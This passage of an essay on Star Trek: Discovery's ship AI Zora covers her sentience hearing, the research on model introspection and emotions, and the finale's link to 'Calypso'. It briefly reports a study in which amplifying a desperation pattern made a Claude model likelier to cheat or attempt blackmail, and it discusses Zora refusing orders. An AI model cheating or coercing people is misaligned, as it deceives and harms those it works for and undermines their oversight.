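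DeCandido adored this solution. Equipment can't be sentient, but a sentient being can enlist, and Starfleet has regulations for officers who disobey. He much preferred it to the failsafe, which he called horrid. The Spool also found it rousing, despite its complaints. Enlistment deals with the refusal more honestly than the ruling does, because it treats Zora as someone who can make a promise and answer for breaking it. But it offers weaker protection, because Starfleet can lock up a disobedient lieutenant, while Zora controls the ship's locks. Kovich's extraction method might serve as a last resort that doesn't kill her, though nobody discusses how they would use it on an unwilling ship.

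### The evidence compared with real research

Kovich's panel relies on what Zora says about herself, how she behaves and what it finds inside her. Researchers have studied real language models in similar ways. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected the planted concepts only about a fifth of the time, so self-reports can have some basis and still be unreliable.

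Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) found internal patterns in a Claude model that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat or attempt blackmail. The researchers did not conclude that the model felt anything, but the result supports Stamets's worry about what Zora's emotions might make her do.

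The panel's warmth towards Zora adds little to the evidence that she has feelings. Kang and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate passages written by a Claude model and found that it seemed more conscious when it reflected on itself or expressed emotions. Zora does both throughout the hearing, so she would probably have won the panel's sympathy whether or not she felt anything.

### A feeling that proves right

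Later in the season, Zora's feelings prove useful. In the University of Auckland's *Species Ten-C* (2022), she tells Stamets that something has felt wrong for hours, and though her diagnostics show no fault, she has learned to trust her feelings. Stamets, who had wanted the failsafe, takes her seriously and sends her to Culber, who talks it through with her while they play Gray's game.

They trace the feeling to around the time of a malfunction in the ship's replicators. The engineer who repaired it is missing, although Zora's sensors still show the engineer aboard. Zora then searches the records for that part of the ship and finds that somebody briefly opened an access panel. Behind the panel is a device that an intruder had used to numb a patch of her hull, so that Book's ship could attach without her noticing.

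Zora had sensed a problem that the diagnostics missed, though she couldn't yet identify it. This doesn't prove that her unease felt like anything, but it gives the crew a practical reason to listen when she reports it. They find the device too late, and Book's ship breaks away moments later.

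## 2024 to 2026: the series ends by sending Zora to wait for Craft

By the end of the fourth season, Zora had a place in Starfleet and friends who talked to her when she was frightened. That made "Calypso" harder to explain, because someone still had to leave her alone in deep space for almost a thousand years. *Discovery* sent her there only in the last half hour of its final episode.

### The dates stop adding up

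When the short came out, the series was set in the 2250s, so Zora's wait seemed to end in the 3200s. Then the second season ended with the ship and crew jumping to the 32nd century. If the crew left Discovery only after that jump, Craft's pod would have to reach the ship around 4200.

DeCandido noticed the problem in October 2019, in *Elevator Pitch*, his review of a later short. He couldn't tell whether the thousand years began before the jump or after it. He thought the newly delivered shuttle ruled out a start after the jump, because he didn't see how a ship stuck 900 years in the future could receive one.

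The third season dealt with that in 2020, when the crew found that a reduced Starfleet still existed and could presumably supply one. But the season also made the series harder to reconcile with "Calypso", because Starfleet rebuilt Discovery with 32nd-century technology and added an "A" to its number. The ship in "Calypso" is plain NCC-1031, as Michelle Paradise, who ran the series with Kurtzman, pointed out in StarTrek.com's *WARP FIVE*.

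### A hint in "Face the Strange"

Sean Cochran, who shares the story credit for "Calypso", wrote the fifth-season episode "Face the Strange", from April 2024. In it, thieves plant a device on Discovery that throws the ship back and forth through time. Burnham and her new first officer, Rayner, are beaming to the bridge when the device goes off, so they stay as they are while nearly everyone else reverts to who they were in each period.

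One jump takes the pair almost 30 years ahead, to 3218. According to StarTrek.com's recap, they find the bridge abandoned and "Que Sera, Sera" playing, and Zora asks whether they are real or another dream. Her crew died decades earlier. The Breen, a hostile power, have destroyed the Federation's headquarters, and the wreck is visible through the window. Zora's memory is now unreliable, but she works out the pattern of the jumps and pleads with the pair to set things right, which they do.

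This can't be the future of "Calypso", because Zora has been alone for decades, not centuries, and her crew died aboard instead of leaving. But TrekCore's review noted that the shots from Zora's point of view mirror the short, and suggested that she might have dreamt the events of "Calypso". She had already shown signs of dreaming in the fourth season. A dream would explain the hull, the number and the shuttle, but it would also mean that Craft never existed.

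### "Life, Itself"

The writers decided to keep Craft. *Discovery*'s last episode, "Life, Itself", came out on 30 May 2024. Its main story ends with Saru's wedding in 3191, and a coda then jumps ahead 30 years, a gap Paradise confirmed to Britt. *Discovery Showrunner Explains How the Finale's Surprising Twists Fit Trek Canon* therefore dates the coda to about 3221. Adding Zora's wait of almost a thousand years again puts "Calypso" at roughly 4200.

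Burnham is now an admiral and married to Book. Their grown son, who has just become a captain, flies her to Starfleet headquarters, where robots are taking the "A" off Discovery's hull. She will lead the ship's final mission. In StarTrek.com's recap, the screens on the bridge display "Resetting For Mission Protocols", and the interior is back in its 23rd-century form.

The Mary Sue transcribed part of Burnham's conversation with Zora. Burnham will take the ship to a point in deep space, where she and the crew will leave it. "After that, you wait," she says. Zora asks what for. Burnham can't tell her, because the mission is a Red Directive, so secret that even the admiral in charge doesn't know its purpose. Burnham has overheard only one word, "craft", and isn't sure whether it means a person or a vessel. Zora replies that she'll find out eventually.

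Burnham tells Zora that she will miss her and will probably die before the wait is over. Zora has mixed feelings about this. Burnham says that everything ends, but that when Zora returns she can find and meet the crew's descendants, the next generation of her extended family. Then Burnham sits in the captain's chair and imagines her old crew around her, young again and hugging. Zora says she is ready, and Discovery leaves dock past a huge formation of Starfleet ships and jumps away.

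### What still doesn't fit

The coda explains the date, the hull and the number. It also explains the shuttle's delivery, since a ship leaving headquarters could easily take on a new one just before departure. But the shuttle itself is now odd, because the one in "Calypso" could barely have reached Alcor IV when new, whereas the one that brings Burnham to headquarters jumps through deep space while she chats with her son. Starfleet may have supplied an antique to match the rest of the ship, though nobody mentions it.

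Nobody says why the ship had to look old, either. The Star Trek novelist Christopher L. Bennett complained about this in the comments on *Leave Behind All Good Things at the Endgame* (2024), DeCandido's review of the finale for Reactor. He chose to believe that Starfleet had already restored Discovery as a museum ship, but admitted that the "A" should then have been removed earlier. The message on the screens suggests instead that the old look is part of the mission, which would make sense if the planners knew what Craft would find.

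They do seem to know something, because somebody at headquarters has the name "Craft" almost a thousand years early, and it isn't his true name, only the one he tells Zora to use. In the same episode, Kovich, the official who judged Zora's case, reveals that he used to be a time-travelling agent called Daniels, a character from *Star Trek: Enterprise*. CinemaBlend inferred that the ship has to be out there for the sake of the timeline, which is a reasonable guess, but the episode doesn't confirm it.

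Zora's own words in the short are harder to reconcile with the series. She tells Craft that she has been changing since the crew left. Bennett, who rewatched "Calypso" after the finale, took this to mean that she became sentient during those years, but in the series she was sentient well before then. She could just mean that she has kept changing. Her claim that kindness "never really came up" is hard to believe after all that Gray, Burnham and Stamets did for her. Within the story, either she has forgotten them or she wants Craft's sympathy. The line doesn't fit because Chabon wrote it two years before the series gave her any friends.

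The series improves on the short in one way, by giving Zora a possible reason for never breaking the order to hold position. She has refused an order before but then agreed to swear an oath to Starfleet, so when she tells Craft that she cannot disobey, she may mean that she won't break her word.

It remains unclear why Zora stays put once Craft has arrived. Bennett argued that if Craft were the point of the mission, her orders would have lapsed and she could have flown him home, so she must be waiting for something else. He suggested that Burnham was perhaps allowed to hear the word "Craft" because it was incidental. This fits the short better than the obvious reading, that Craft is the point of the mission, because Zora's order in the short is to wait for her crew. It also means that Starfleet doesn't go to enormous trouble to rescue a man who is fighting the V'draysh, its own descendants.

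The name "V'draysh" is a smaller problem. Bennett counted its use in both the 32nd century and Craft's time, about a thousand years later, as another glitch. The word could have survived that long, but its appearance in the third season suggests that the writers then expected Craft's war to be much closer to the 32nd century.

### Three days to film an ending

Some of this vagueness comes from haste. Den of Geek's *Star Trek Discovery Ending Explained* reports that filming on the fifth season finished in November 2022, when a sixth was still expected, and that the streaming service, by then called Paramount+, announced the cancellation in March 2023. At that point the finale ended with Burnham and Book walking off along a beach after the wedding.

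Sonequa Martin-Green, who plays Burnham, later recalled that the showrunners had wanted a two-hour finale or at least an extra episode, but Paramount+ turned down both. They got about 12 pages, according to Bleeding Cool's report of her remarks. Paradise told TV Insider that they had seven or eight weeks to write and prepare the coda and three days to shoot it. They also had to finish before a possible strike in May, she explained in Solzy at the Movies' *Michelle Paradise on Star Trek* (2024). The studio had already taken down several standing sets, but the bridge was still there.

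Paradise has given slightly different accounts of the sixth season. She told Variety that its story, "nascent as it was", would eventually have connected the series with "Calypso". She told TV Insider she was in the very early stages of a story that would "ultimately" tie up the short. But when Den of Geek asked how a sixth season might have changed things, she said she couldn't really answer because they hadn't got far enough.

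These accounts are compatible if she knew where the season would end but not how it would get there. The bolder claim that "Calypso" was to be the season's "central narrative engine" appears in the article's own wording, not in its quotations from her.

Even with more time, the writers might not have given a reason for the mission. Paradise told CinemaBlend that the scene was meant to be "a little bit cryptic", and told Britt that every version that went into the plot weakened the emotion. Viewers had heard all season about a Red Directive, which Starfleet keeps secret, so the writers could use the term to send the ship away without explaining why.

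### How viewers took it

DeCandido called the link to "Calypso" "very clumsy" but was glad of it. He loved the short, liked seeing Annabelle Wallis get a farewell scene as Zora, and preferred no explanation to a bad one. The Mary Sue published a more positive review, which described the unexplained mission as fitting for a season about accepting that you won't get all the answers.

Others could not see why the series spent its last minutes on Zora's mission. TrekCore's review of the finale thought the beach was a perfect ending and noted that many people around the world had never been able to watch "Calypso". Gizmodo called the mission an "absolutely insane" way to end the series, and doubted that there had been a discrepancy to fix, because the gap between the series and the short was so large. That is a fair point about the date, but the gap doesn't explain the ship's old hull. One commenter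 on Reactor was baffled by the mission and blamed not having seen "Calypso", then came back to say that they had seen it and forgotten it, and the mission still made no sense.

Paradise wanted the coda to work both for viewers who knew about Craft and for those who didn't. For viewers who had never heard of him, it works as Burnham's goodbye to her ship. It is a much stranger ending for Zora, because they never learn why Starfleet leaves a friend in deep space.

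People who knew the short had a different complaint. C.T. Phipps, another commenter there, said that making Craft Zora's mission tainted the love story by turning her behaviour into manipulation. That goes too far, since Burnham gives her no instructions about him. But the coda does change their meeting. When a stranger tells Zora to call him Craft, she ought to recognise the one word she was given, and nothing in the short suggests that she does. Their meeting also looks less like an accident, and several of these viewers thought the accident was the best thing about it.

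### Is it wrong to leave her there?

TrekCore's reviewer thought it "kind of cruel" to leave a sentient being alone for 1,000 years. A Reactor commenter called Jeff L objected that Starfleet could have told Zora where and when to be and kept her in company until then, as a talking museum exhibit if necessary, since Discovery's experimental drive can take it almost anywhere in an instant. Bennett replied that the sphere she grew out of was already immensely old, so a thousand years would be "just a long nap to her".

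The sphere's age is a poor guide to how Zora will handle the wait. She has the sphere's memories, but she has been a person for only about 30 years, all of them spent among people. She chose caring for the crew as her purpose in life, and the mission separates her from them. "Face the Strange" is the closest thing to evidence of what solitude does to her. In that episode, after less than 30 years alone, she can't tell visitors from dreams, though damage from the time device or the Breen attack may be the cause instead of loneliness. Burnham saw Zora in that state and remembers it, but still asks her to wait more than 30 times as long.

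A better defence is that Zora belongs to Starfleet, which orders its people to endure worse than a long wait. She was glad to join, she raises no objection here, and she says she's ready. But nobody in the scene asks her, and she hears about the wait when the ship is almost ready to go. At her hearing she had said that the ship was her body, and Starfleet has now returned it to its state of centuries ago, with no sign that anyone consulted her. Gizmodo took the mission to be Kovich's. If so, he sent her away after having declared her a new life-form.

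Military service can also demand more of someone who doesn't age. A human officer can serve Starfleet for one lifetime at most, and can usually resign. Zora's service has no such limit, and once the crew has gone she has nobody to resign to. A good enough reason might justify asking this of her, but she couldn't properly agree without knowing it, and Burnham doesn't know it either.

For the same reason, Burnham can't know that Zora will come back and meet the crew's descendants. She says it as a comfort and may well believe it. When Craft's pod drifts into range almost a thousand years later, Zora is still holding position for her crew.
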